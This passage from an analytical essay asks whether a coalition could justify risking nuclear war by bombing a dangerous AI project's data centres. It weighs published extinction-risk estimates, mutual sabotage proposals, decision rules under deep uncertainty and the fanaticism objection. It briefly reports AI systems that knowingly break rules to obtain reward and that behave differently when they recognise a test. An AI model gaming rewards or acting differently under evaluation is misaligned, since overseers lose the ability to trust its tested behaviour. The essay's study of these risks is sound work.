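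The tournament allows a fair comparison of the two dangers because the same organisers asked specialists and superforecasters similar questions about each. Specialists gave AI extinction about seven and a half times the probability that superforecasters did, and the ratio was almost the same for extinction through nuclear war. The groups were much closer on a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity, which specialists thought twice as likely as superforecasters did. Forecasters seem to disagree more the less an event resembles anything that has happened, whether the cause is nuclear war or AI.

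The following year, Katja Grace and colleagues ran a larger survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median estimate was 5 per cent among respondents asked about AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 10 per cent among those asked about the same outcome resulting from a failure to control AI. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome, so the second figure should be lower than the first. The averages, about 16 and 19 per cent, were well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers.

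Both versions of the question also combine extinction with disempowerment. Permanent rule by machines over living people would be terrible, but it would not involve 8 billion deaths. Using the survey's 5 per cent to calculate lives lost therefore overstates the deaths by an unknown amount.

The highest recent figures come from individuals. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10 per cent for human extinction through AI in the next ten years. If the risk is spread evenly over the decade, that is more than 25 times the yearly risk implied by the specialists in the 2022 tournament. Hubinger had seen four more years of progress than they had, and he works with the most advanced systems. But he is one person, and people who think AI is likely to kill everyone have a strong reason to enter his field. Anderson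 sets his estimate beside Elon Musk's 20 per cent chance of "annihilation" and the 25 per cent chance that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave to things going "really, really badly", a phrase that could cover many outcomes in which most people survive.

Some evidence supports these opinions, but it does not yield a percentage. Rendall and colleagues point to AI systems that knowingly break rules to obtain the reward their training offers, and to others that change their behaviour when they recognise a test. This evidence supports the first part of the argument for extinction risk, that AI may pursue goals its makers did not intend. It is weaker support for the later parts, that such a system would defeat all of humanity and that nobody would stop it in time. Rendall and colleagues quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident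 either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

AI risk is in one respect easier to study than nuclear-war risk, because researchers can run the same model through thousands of tests, change its training and look for the cause of its behavior. Nobody can repeat the Cuban missile crisis with a different president. This advantage is smaller if the model can detect that it is being tested, and smaller still for systems that do not exist yet. Even so, a government whose inspectors had access to a particular AI project could learn a good deal about it in a year, but would learn very little more about nuclear escalation in that time.

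All these estimates concern AI in general, and no survey apportions the risk among laboratories or projects.

### Whether threats and strikes would work

The blogger titotal argued in 2023 that Yudkowsky's proposal would fail whatever one thought of the danger from AI. titotal imagined Xi Jinping becoming convinced that AI threatened everyone and telling the United States to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research within six months, or China would bomb Silicon Valley's data centres. titotal put the chance of American compliance below 1 per cent. The United States would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would invite further ultimatums from China and others. It would more probably speed up its AI research to try to find a defence against missiles, sacrifice safety to save time, and move its data centres where China could not find or hit them. When the deadline passed, China would have to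 either back down with nothing gained or start a war.

If titotal is right, a threat makes the hidden project more dangerous, a strike less likely to stop it, and war more likely. Iraq's response to Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor gives this argument some support, since Iraq then pursued nuclear weapons in secret and on a larger scale. A smaller example is Amazon's response to the Iranian strikes of 2026, when it advised customers to move their computing to other regions. A training run is harder to move than a bank's records because it needs thousands of specialised chips in one place or closely connected, but a state that expected an attack could disperse the chips in advance.

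A commenter on titotal's post replied that Yudkowsky was describing how to enforce a treaty, and that treaties are often backed by force. The reply has some merit, because a coalition that has stopped its own large training runs asks a country to accept a limit that everyone else has accepted, while a single rival issuing an ultimatum asks it to fall behind. The coalition can publish its terms years in advance, so compliance sets no precedent for other demands. A coalition that included both the United States and China could also cut off most of the supply of advanced chips. Another commenter answered that most treaties rely on economic sanctions or the threat that others will stop complying too, not on armed force.

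titotal had anticipated the reply about treaties. If a nuclear-armed state refuses to sign and ignores every other form of pressure, the coalition is back to threatening a power that can retaliate. That seems right about the hardest case, though it understates how much a broad coalition could reduce the number of such cases. A government that might defy one rival for the sake of prestige would find it harder to defy its suppliers, its neighbours and its own allies together. The benefit comes mostly from isolating the government, and bombs add little to it.

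titotal also argued that force would be unnecessary in any world prepared to use it. A world that feared AI enough to risk nuclear war could spend billions or trillions on making AI safe, put far more researchers on the problem, and deal with a defiant state by sanctions or by cutting off its internet access and chips. The chance of extinction would be lower in such a world than it is today, so the benefit of a strike would be lower too.

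The point about sanctions concerns necessity. The point about extinction risk concerns proportionality, but it only partly supports titotal's case. In a careful world, a replacement project would be less dangerous. On the moderate estimate used earlier, if the replacement's chance of causing extinction fell from 50 to 10 per cent, the break-even escalation risk would rise from 0.8 to 1.4 per cent, making the strike more worthwhile. The strike would become less worthwhile only if the defiant government also adopted the safety research that others had funded.

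At the time, titotal accepted that the proposal might make sense for Yudkowsky, who thought extinction almost certain. titotal conceded too much, because someone that pessimistic gains little from stopping one project, and even less if threats speed up research and drive it into hiding.

### Whether states would sabotage each other

Some strategists think states will attack each other's AI projects whether or not anyone signs a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival close to dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project, first covertly, for example through cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. Since every government would expect this, none would try to race ahead. The proposal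 concerns dominance by a rival as well as loss of control, so it does not require governments to believe that AI will kill everyone.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that mutual sabotage would be stable. States would need to be able to monitor and damage each other's AI projects. Security would have to be strong enough to keep an AI out of terrorists' hands but weak enough for a rival government to break through. Those conditions may hold while training takes many thousands of chips, and fail later. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under mutual sabotage and low under an agreed global halt. They work for MIRI, which favours the halt, and the ratings are their judgement rather than the output of a model.

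At the other extreme is a 2025 working paper on preventive attack in the race for advanced AI, by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, an American research organisation. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place Burdette's work at the low end of the range of opinion on how likely such attacks are and Hendrycks's at the high end, and say that the two "vary dramatically".

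Rendall and colleagues take a middle position. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is unclear whether sabotage would work. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might do the same to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. That would be most likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The rival would also believe at that point that it had most to lose from an attack, so the evidence that strengthens the case for a strike could also raise the risk of escalation.

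These writers are predicting whether governments would attack, not what would happen afterwards, but their disagreement still affects the comparison. If preventive attacks are as unlikely as Burdette and Demelash are said to believe, a defiant government has good reason to treat the coalition's threat as a bluff, and deterrence is more likely to fail. If attacks are likely in any case, part of the war risk exists whatever the coalition does, and the coalition's own strike adds less to it.

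Credible commitments might lower the escalation risk. Patell and Guest propose that the United States commit not to use powerful AI to destroy other countries as independent states, because countries that fear this might accept the danger of nuclear war to prevent it. A coalition considering a strike is in the reverse position but has a similar problem, because its target may suspect that the coalition is using talk of human extinction as a cover for keeping AI to itself. That suspicion would be harder to maintain if inspectors could confirm that the coalition had shut down its own large projects. There is no data on how much this would reduce the chance of retaliation.

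### Putting the estimates into the comparison

The published estimates can replace some of the invented figures in the moderate case. The strike's chance of success remains 20 per cent, and the chance of a fatal replacement remains 50 per cent. The calculation also assumes that all of the AI extinction risk comes from the one project, which favours the strike. The last two columns give the break-even escalation risk for the largest and smallest wars that Xia and colleagues modelled, counting deaths from hunger.

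| Estimate of AI extinction risk | War kills 5 billion | War kills 255 million |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022: 0.4% by 2100 | 0.06% | 1.3% |
| AI specialists, 2022: 3% by 2100 | 0.5% | 9.4% |
| Hubinger, 2026: 10% within a decade | 1.6% | 31% |

The acceptable risk is 25 times higher with Hubinger's estimate than with the superforecasters', and about 20 times higher for the smaller war than for the larger one. Uncertainty about nuclear war therefore matters nearly as much as uncertainty about AI, even before estimating the chance of retaliation. If a strike added between 2 and 10 percentage points to the risk of war, as the survey by Williams and colleagues might suggest, it would fail in every row for the larger war (first column). For the smaller war (second column), it would fail across that range with the superforecasters' estimate and pass across it with Hubinger's. With the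 AI specialists' estimate, it would pass at 2 points and narrowly fail at 10. With the lowest estimates from the Carnegie Endowment workshops, the strike would pass in all six cells.

Some of these inputs have much more evidence behind them than others. Military planners can draw on long experience to estimate the deaths at the data centre and the chance of destroying the building. Estimates of the death toll of a nuclear war come from models that other scientists can check and improve. Historical cases give some idea of how governments respond to bombing and to threats, but not enough to say whether a state would abandon AI or rebuild in secret. A government would have to rely on judgement to estimate the danger of the particular project, the danger of its replacement, and the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war. The people best qualified to make these judgements disagree most about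 the chance of nuclear war.

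## Choosing when the probabilities are not known

The expected-value comparison needs figures for both the danger of an AI project and the escalation risk, but experts disagree widely about both. The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that this kind of ignorance differs from ordinary risk. A gambler at a roulette wheel faces risk because she knows the probability of each number but not where the ball will land. Someone who can list the possible outcomes but has no sound basis for assigning them probabilities faces what Knight called uncertainty and many philosophers now call deep uncertainty. John Maynard Keynes thought the prospect of a European war was uncertain in this sense.

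Some economists deny that probabilities are ever unknown in this sense. Milton Friedman held that we can treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a numerical probability, since their choices reveal one. On this view, a government that bombed a data centre would reveal roughly how dangerous it thought the AI project there was. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein replies in *‘We simply do not know’* that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but it doesn't follow that the dogs know the odds. He also cites Jon Elster's example of a political scientist who could, if pressed, state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though nobody would act on that number.

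Sunstein accepts that complete ignorance is rare. Regulators can usually say that a probability lies within some range, even if they can't say where in it, which he calls bounded uncertainty. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic about AI, arguing that we can't reliably rank the risk of extinction against other risks, let alone put a number on it. He also doubts that it is prudent to act on experts' guesses. His view of ranking seems too strong when applied to particular projects. An inspector who has visited two laboratories may have good reason to think one more dangerous than the other, even if she can't put a figure on either.

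### A range in place of one number

Daniel Ellsberg devised the best-known example of how people respond to unknown probabilities. An urn contains ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests that they think blue is less likely than red. But many of the same people would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", which suggests that they think blue is more likely than red. No single probability for blue fits both choices. These people seem to prefer bets with known odds.

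That preference would not help a government choose between striking and holding back, because the chance of nuclear retaliation and the chance of extinction are both unknown. Only the number of deaths at the data centre has odds that are close to known.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a way to represent such ignorance, in which a person has a set of probabilities instead of one. We can imagine the set as the opinions of a committee, whose estimates of the chance of drawing a blue marble run from zero to two-thirds. The person thinks one option is better than another if every member does, and finds the two incomparable if the members disagree.

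Suppose the committee estimates the project's danger at 0.4 to 10 per cent, the lowest and highest figures in the table of published estimates, and the escalation risk at 0.5 to 10 per cent. As in the moderate case, the strike has a 20 per cent chance of success, there is a 50 per cent chance of a fatal replacement, and a nuclear war would kill 5 billion people. The table gives expected lives saved minus expected lives lost.

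| Danger of the project | Escalation risk 0.5% | Escalation risk 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | −22 million | −497 million |
| 10% | +55 million | −420 million |

The strike passes if the escalation risk is less than about a sixth of the project's danger, and fails otherwise. Some committee members would therefore approve it and others reject it, so the committee as a whole cannot decide by expected value.

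A range of probabilities can still settle some cases. If no member put the project's danger above 3 per cent, the highest acceptable escalation risk would be 0.48 per cent. That is below the lowest estimate of the actual risk, so every member would reject the strike. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, compares three rules for choosing with sets of probabilities. All three exclude an option when a single alternative has a higher expected value under every probability in the set.

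The rules differ over what to do when the committee is split. Maximality permits any option that the committee does not unanimously rank below another. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* presents it as a natural extension of expected value. Under maximality, the coalition may either strike or hold back. Both options would still be permitted if the coalition found a way to destroy the chips without killing the thirty guards and technicians, because that slight improvement wouldn't resolve the committee's disagreement about the nuclear risk.

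Maximality is a doubtful test of proportionality, because it would permit a state to risk millions of lives because of one estimate among many. The opposite test requires the strike to be proportionate on every estimate. Since the project's danger could be as low as 0.4 per cent, the escalation risk would have to be below 0.064 per cent on every estimate, and hardly any strike on a nuclear-armed state could meet that condition. The choice between these tests depends on who bears the burden of proof. Just war theory gives some reason to place it on the coalition, since innocent people have a right not to be killed, but a burden that no evidence could meet would amount to a ban on such strikes.

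To follow what most of the estimates support, the coalition must decide how much weight each one deserves. Giving them weights, whether equal or unequal, assigns probabilities to the probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article shows that one can then average the estimates into a single figure. The coalition would again be relying on ordinary expected value, with the same doubts about whether its number meant anything.

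### Weighing the worst and best estimates

Maxmin expected utility is a more cautious rule. As Stefánsson describes it, the rule selects the option whose lowest expected value is at least as high as that of any alternative. Here, that means the option with the fewest expected deaths on its worst estimate.

If the coalition holds back, its worst estimate is a 10 per cent chance of extinction, or 800 million expected deaths. The strike would reduce that chance to 9 per cent, or 720 million expected deaths, but at the highest estimate of the escalation risk it would add 500 million from nuclear war, for a total of 1.22 billion. The coalition should therefore hold back. If the highest estimate of the escalation risk were 1 per cent, the strike's worst total would be 770 million, and the same rule would favour the strike.

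Caution can thus support either side. The rule uses only the highest estimate of each danger, so the people most alarmed about AI and about nuclear war determine the result. A government that wanted to strike would have an incentive to find an AI expert with a higher estimate.

Stefánsson thinks the rule is arguably too cautious and mentions an alternative that averages each option's best and worst expected values, giving more weight to the worst the more pessimistic the decision-maker is. If the escalation risk is between 0.5 and 1 per cent, the most favourable estimates give 32 million expected deaths from holding back and 54 million from striking. The least favourable give 800 million and 770 million. The alternative favours striking if the official gives the worst case more than about 42 per cent of the weight, so a pessimistic official may decide to strike when an optimistic one who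 accepts the same estimates would hold back.

It is hard to see why the lives of people in other countries should depend on an official's temperament. The mixing rule also ignores some of the information in the range. With the original range for the escalation risk, up to 10 per cent, holding back has both the better best case and the better worst case, so the rule favours it whatever the weights. But if the project were very dangerous and retaliation unlikely, the strike would save 55 million expected lives. The rule does not compare the two options on that combination of estimates.

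### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

Someone who distrusts even probability ranges could ignore probabilities altogether. Under the maximin rule, one chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

Extinction is the worst outcome of holding back. It is also the worst outcome of striking, because the strike might fail or another project might cause extinction later. Maximin therefore ranks the two options equally. One could break the tie by arguing that a nuclear war followed by extinction is worse than extinction alone, but maximin would then rule out every strike with any chance of retaliation, even one that was 99 per cent likely to remove the danger.

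If a strike were certain to end all risk of extinction from AI, maximin would give the opposite answer. It would require the coalition to strike even if nuclear war were sure to follow, because a war with survivors is less bad than extinction. If the war itself might kill everyone, the two options would tie again. A tiny change in probability can therefore reverse maximin's answer if it makes an outcome possible or rules one out.

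The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin only under conditions taken from John Rawls, who used the rule in his theory of justice. Gardiner's example, which Sunstein quotes, offers two options. One leads either to $100 or to being shot, and the other leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. If we know nothing about the probabilities, the extra $50 is not worth the chance of being shot. Gardiner's precautionary principle recommends avoiding the worst case when all of the following hold:

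- The chooser has no reliable information about the probabilities.
- The chooser cares little for anything they might gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they reject have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic.

A strike on a nuclear-armed state might satisfy the condition about probabilities, although planners know something about their chance of destroying the building. It does not satisfy the condition about gains, because the coalition might give up peace between the great powers, which nobody regards as a small extra benefit. The condition about unacceptable outcomes does not help the coalition choose, because it could hardly accept either nuclear war or extinction. Rawls had in mind a chooser with a tolerable minimum to fall back on. Striking does not provide one, and neither does holding back if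 extinction is a realistic possibility.

Inspections or a negotiated pause come closer to meeting the conditions, because they create little danger of their own. But Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst cases of AI would mean giving up extraordinary gains in health, safety and income. That makes it hard to say that people care little about what they would give up.

Sunstein also thinks that Gardiner's conditions risk making the principle trivial, since everybody would pay a dollar to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe. The difficult cases are those where precaution is expensive. A society that used maximin in all of them could spend everything on one remote catastrophe and have nothing left for dangers that were 90 per cent likely. He rejects the common objection that maximin assumes infinite aversion to risk, because it relies on probabilities that the chooser is assumed not to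 have. But he accepts that the objection is partly right when people know the range in which the probabilities lie. A coalition that knew the project's danger was between 0.4 and 10 per cent could not defend maximin by claiming complete ignorance.

### Precaution against both catastrophes

Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, proposes the less rigid rule of guarding against the worst case whenever a decision could end in catastrophe. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Politicians delay precautions that have immediate costs but much later benefits. And decision-makers need to distinguish risk from uncertainty.

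The point about delay supports early action on AI, because a leader who restricts a profitable industry today may get no credit for a disaster that never happens. It is a weaker reason to bomb a data centre, because a leader who hesitates to do so may fear an immediate nuclear strike rather than be neglecting the distant future. The other two grounds apply to both catastrophes, since people can underestimate the risk of nuclear war as easily as that of AI extinction, and nobody has reliable odds for either.

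The difficulty affects most versions of the precautionary principle. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* objects that the principle offers no guidance because it "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". A government required both to avoid any action that might cause catastrophe and to prevent any possible catastrophe may neither bomb the data centre nor leave it standing.

Making the principle more precise does not necessarily help. The philosopher Martin Peterson showed that some precise versions conflict with other criteria for making decisions. Some defenders replied that his results did not cover deep uncertainty, where the principle is supposed to be most useful. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends the results to those cases and to cases where the values at stake cannot readily be compared.

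Governments have already used precaution to argue for war. Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, compare the American security strategy of 2002 with environmental policy. George W. Bush argued that the greater a threat was, the greater the risk of inaction, even if the time and place of an attack remained uncertain. Environmentalists had said much the same about pollution and climate change. Before the invasion of Iraq, American and British leaders also shifted the burden of proof, requiring Saddam Hussein to show that he had no weapons of mass destruction, and the invading forces found no stockpiles of them.

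Stern and Wiener describe the choice as one between errors, since a policy that makes a surprise attack less likely to succeed also makes a needless war more likely. They don't rule out early action, but they want officials to assess all the risks an intervention would reduce or create. They propose that a White House office review security measures beforehand, as one already did for health and environmental rules. A coalition could adopt a similar procedure for strikes on data centres. It would still have to decide how to weigh the risks, but the officials who assessed the danger of the AI project would have to consider retaliation in the same document.

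One criticism of precautionary measures, made in Cato Institute commentary on defence policy, is that they "exchange an uncertain risk for a sure one". That fairly describes the Iraq war, because the invasion was certain to kill people. A strike on a data centre is certain to cause a small amount of harm but might cause vastly more, so it mostly exchanges one uncertain risk for another.

In *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle*, the economist John Quiggin (writing as John Q, 2004) argues that starting a preventive war and not starting one only seem symmetrical. People tend to overestimate their own capabilities, and every model of a decision leaves out relevant factors. He thinks these omissions usually make a plan look better than it is, and that the effect is stronger when people understand the problem less. He therefore favours a rule against preventive war, even for people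 who judge actions by their consequences.

His argument applies strongly to a strike, because planners may overlook a second copy of the model, a frightened general or an ally who leaves the coalition. But it also applies to a laboratory's plan to control a superintelligence, a problem that people understand even less. If plans tend to be overoptimistic, the coalition should lower its estimate of the strike's chance of success and raise its estimates of both the nuclear risk and the AI risk. These changes could strengthen or weaken the case for striking, but the argument clearly favours doing less of anything drastic, including building the system.

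None of these rules accounts well for the advantage of waiting. Stefánsson suggests that a decision-maker who lacks probabilities might postpone the choice, or prefer options that leave room to respond to new evidence. A strike cannot be undone, but a coalition that waits a month can still strike afterwards, and inspectors might use that time to learn enough to estimate the danger roughly. This advantage lasts only until the project becomes too dangerous to stop, and nobody knows when that would be.

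### Nuclear war and Soviet domination

Philosophers debated a similar choice during the Cold War. The United States could keep its nuclear weapons and risk nuclear war, or give them up and risk Soviet domination, a lesser disaster that many thought more likely. In 1980 Gregory Kavka argued that neither expected value nor maximin could plausibly settle the matter. He assumed that nobody had reliable figures for the probabilities or for how bad the outcomes were, but that people could rank both. For such cases he proposed the disaster avoidance principle, under which it is rational to choose "the alternative that minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence".

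Kavka believed that nuclear war under deterrence was less likely than Soviet domination under disarmament, so he concluded that deterrence was permissible. He accepted a smaller chance of the worse disaster to avoid a larger chance of the lesser one. In the AI case, extinction is the worse disaster, and the coalition risks it by not striking. By Kavka's reasoning, an official who thought that nuclear war after a strike was more likely than extinction without one would have a reason not to strike.

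McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, showed that Kavka's ranking was incomplete. Deterrence and disarmament each carry some risk of both nuclear war and Soviet domination. To show that deterrence made disaster less likely overall, Kavka also needed to assume that nuclear war under disarmament was at least as likely as Soviet domination under deterrence. McMahan doubted this because the Soviet Union would have had no defensive reason to attack a country without nuclear weapons. Supporters of deterrence themselves also warned that small weaknesses in the American position might let the Soviets coerce the United States into surrender.

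The same gap appears in the AI case. Suppose the chance of extinction is 5 per cent without a strike and 4.5 per cent with one, while the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent without a strike and 3 per cent with one. Ignoring the chance that both happen, the risk of disaster is 6 per cent without a strike and 7.5 per cent with one, so the coalition should hold back. An official who knew only how the four probabilities ranked could not reach that conclusion. She would know that war after a strike was less likely than extinction without one, which favours striking, but also that extinction after a strike was more likely than war without one, which favours holding back.

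Ranking the probabilities is enough to support a strike only if extinction after the strike would be no more likely than nuclear war without it. A strike that lowers the risk of extinction by half a percentage point will seldom meet this condition. In most cases the official needs to know whether the strike reduces the risk of extinction by more than it increases the risk of war, and Kavka designed his principle for people who don't have that information.

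His principle also treats all disasters alike, so extinction's higher death toll doesn't strengthen the case for a strike. In the moderate case, the strike lowers extinction risk by half a percentage point, so it could justify an escalation risk of at most half a point. If we compared expected deaths instead, the limit would be 0.8 points.

McMahan defended a rival principle. A policy is better if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad one more likely, provided that the increase in probability is not significantly greater than the decrease and that other harms do not outweigh the advantage. He used it to argue for American nuclear disarmament, reasoning that nuclear war threatened the existence of future generations and Soviet domination did not. Applied to AI, his principle could support risking nuclear war to prevent extinction. In the AI case,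 each philosopher's principle therefore points to the opposite of his own conclusion about risking nuclear war.

McMahan's principle requires less precise probabilities than an expected-value calculation, but the coalition would still have to know that the rise in war risk was not much greater than the fall in extinction risk, which the estimates discussed earlier don't establish. He also noted that the principle is most convincing when the worse outcome is highly probable, and that if the outcome is improbable, its probability cannot be reduced by much. He limited the principle to cases without other serious harms, which for a strike would include the deaths at the site, any conventional war, and the danger that other states would do the same.

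The philosopher Douglas Lackey reached a conclusion like McMahan's on utilitarian grounds. He compared a two-sided nuclear war under deterrence with a one-sided nuclear attack on a disarmed United States. He calculated that deterrence would be better only if the one-sided attack were more than fifteen times as likely as the two-sided war. He did not believe it was, so he rejected deterrence. His argument required confidence only about the ratio of the two probabilities, so he could make it without knowing either one.

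Applying Lackey's method to the strike starts with comparing the harms. Extinction would kill 1.6 times as many people as a nuclear war with 5 billion deaths, so the strike is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of war by less than 1.6 times the amount by which it lowers the risk of extinction. This requires a much finer judgement than Lackey had to make. People may agree that one danger is not fifteen times as likely as another, yet have no idea whether it is one and a half times or twice as likely. If the war would kill only 255 million people, the ratio rises to about 31, and a rough judgement might be enough. The coalition could therefore use Lackey's method more confidently when considering a strike on a state with a small arsenal, as long as the war did not draw in anyone else.

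### Whether weak evidence should count for less

Some people would avoid these difficulties by giving more weight to harms with better evidence behind them. A moral argument for this is that anyone the coalition endangers can reasonably ask for more than a theory, and that speculative threats are easy to invent. If every imaginable catastrophe counted in full, a government could find a justification for almost any war.

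Most writers on precaution accept some limit of this kind. Hopster reports that scholars who disagree about nearly everything else in the precautionary principle agree that the threat must be a realistic possibility. A danger that meets this threshold counts, and it is not discounted because the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for some other danger. Extinction from AI probably meets the threshold, given how many specialists take it seriously and how some existing systems behave, and an announced threat of nuclear retaliation certainly does.

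A discount beyond that threshold could penalise weak evidence twice. If an official has already lowered her estimate of extinction because the evidence is thin, she should not also give the deaths less weight. The discount makes more sense when she has only a range, since she cannot tell from a wide range how unlikely the harm is. But it would also apply to part of the case against the strike, since the evidence about the chance of retaliation is weak too.

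The main objection is that new dangers always have little historical evidence behind them. Keynes thought that people cope with uncertainty partly by treating the present as a better guide to the future than experience justifies, and Sunstein gives the example of someone who expects AI to be harmless because earlier technologies did not cause horrific harm. A rule that discounted unprecedented events would give extinction the least weight, since nobody could survive it to supply the evidence. Yet some new dangers turn out to be much smaller than people feared. Sunstein also notes that genetically modified crops and nuclear power, once standard examples of unknown catastrophe, now look badly out of date as examples.

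A discount would also reward secrecy, because a government that kept inspectors out of its data centre would weaken the evidence against the project and make a strike harder to justify. Treating secrecy as proof of danger would be no better, as the Iraq war showed. It is more defensible to require evidence about the particular project before anyone bombs it, such as the size of its training run, how its models behave in tests, and whether its engineers can still shut them down. Governments can gather such evidence before a catastrophe, and a coalition that had not seriously tried to do so would have a weak claim that its uncertainty was unavoidable.

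## The fanaticism objection

Even a government that knew every probability exactly could go wrong by multiplying probabilities by stakes. If the stakes are large enough, a tiny chance can outweigh any number of certain deaths. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and many treat it as a reason to reject expected value.

Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* illustrates fanaticism with charities. Charity A is certain to save one life. Charity B has a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people, or ten expected lives, and it seems reasonable to prefer B. But one can keep lowering the chance and raising the number of people. Charity Z has one chance in 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) of saving 10²⁷ people, which is also ten expected lives. Expected value therefore favours Z over A, although choosing Z means letting someone die and almost certainly saving no one.

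*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines fanaticism as the view that, for any finite good, however large, and any probability above zero, however tiny, there is a finite good so much larger that getting it with that probability is better than getting the first for certain. Expected value theory implies fanaticism whenever there is no limit to how good an outcome can be.

The comparison of war and extinction can become fanatical when it counts future people. On Carl Sagan's figure of 500 trillion future people, a strike that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 500 million expected lives. It would pass the expected-value test even if it led to a conventional war certain to kill 400 million people. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the same strike saves 8,000 expected lives. Bostrom has suggested that, since humanity could thrive on Earth for another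 billion years, cutting extinction risk by a millionth of one per cent might be worth a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. That implies 10 quadrillion future people. A one-in-a-million cut would then be worth more than the lives of everyone alive today, so proportionality would permit any war that left enough survivors to rebuild.

This reasoning would not permit much risk of nuclear war, though, because nuclear war might itself end humanity. If nuclear war had a 1 per cent chance of doing so, as assumed earlier, someone who reasoned this way would accept the killing of hundreds of millions of people with conventional weapons but refuse a one-in-5,000 chance of nuclear war.

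### The mugger and the devil

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) shows how a swindler could exploit a person who always follows expected value. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance of repayment at perhaps 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal replies that the larger promise is much harder to believe. This defence works as long as the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows.

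The mugger gets around this by claiming to have magical powers. He asks how likely it is that he has them and would keep any promise he made, however extravagant, and Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected gain is 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

An official can make the same mistake as the victim in Pascal's mugging even if no one claims magical powers. If she estimates a one-in-a-million chance that a strike would save humanity, someone else can assume that people will settle other planets and so multiply the value of the future by a thousand. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) presents a version of the mugging that replaces magic with plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic guesses about how everyday actions might affect it.

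In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) prove that any theory that lets us refuse to pay has another unpleasant feature. In their example, a dying man holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. The next ticket is worth 100 years and works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 trades, the man holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and he dies that night.

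Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it implies that the man's last ticket is better than his first, which is nearly the same as calling it fanatical. On a timid theory, he should stop somewhere, which means that at some point no increase in the prize, however vast, can make up for a minute fall in its probability. A theory that is neither reckless nor timid must reject transitivity, the assumption that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. If a theory is not timid, a big enough prize always makes up for a small enough fall in probability. A finite number of such trades leads from certainty down to any probability above zero, and each trade is an improvement. If transitivity holds, the last ticket is therefore better than the first, and the theory is reckless.

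The same argument applies to losses, which are what a government would face. A reckless government would accept a million certain deaths to avoid a tiny chance of a large enough catastrophe. If the government were timid instead, it would sometimes prefer the risk of a vastly larger catastrophe to a very slightly higher risk of a smaller one. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity about losses is even harder to defend than timidity about gains.

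Recklessness has problems beyond what it implies about the mugger. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, saving two lives if that happens on the first toss, four if on the second, eight if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one expected life, so the expected number of lives saved is infinite, and on a reckless theory the gamble is better than any result it could produce. A reckless government that had just saved a billion people this way would rather give them up and play again. Beckstead and Thomas also show, from modest assumptions, that on a reckless theory any chance of an infinite payoff is better than any finite good. A government that accepted such a theory and thought humanity had even a tiny chance of lasting for ever could justify any finite number of deaths to raise that chance slightly, without needing to estimate the death toll.

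### Wilkinson's defence

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. In his test case, a donor can give $2,000 either to a charity that will certainly save a life with it by distributing bednets, or to speculative physics research that has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. He concludes that funding the research is better, and he argues for this without assuming expected value theory.

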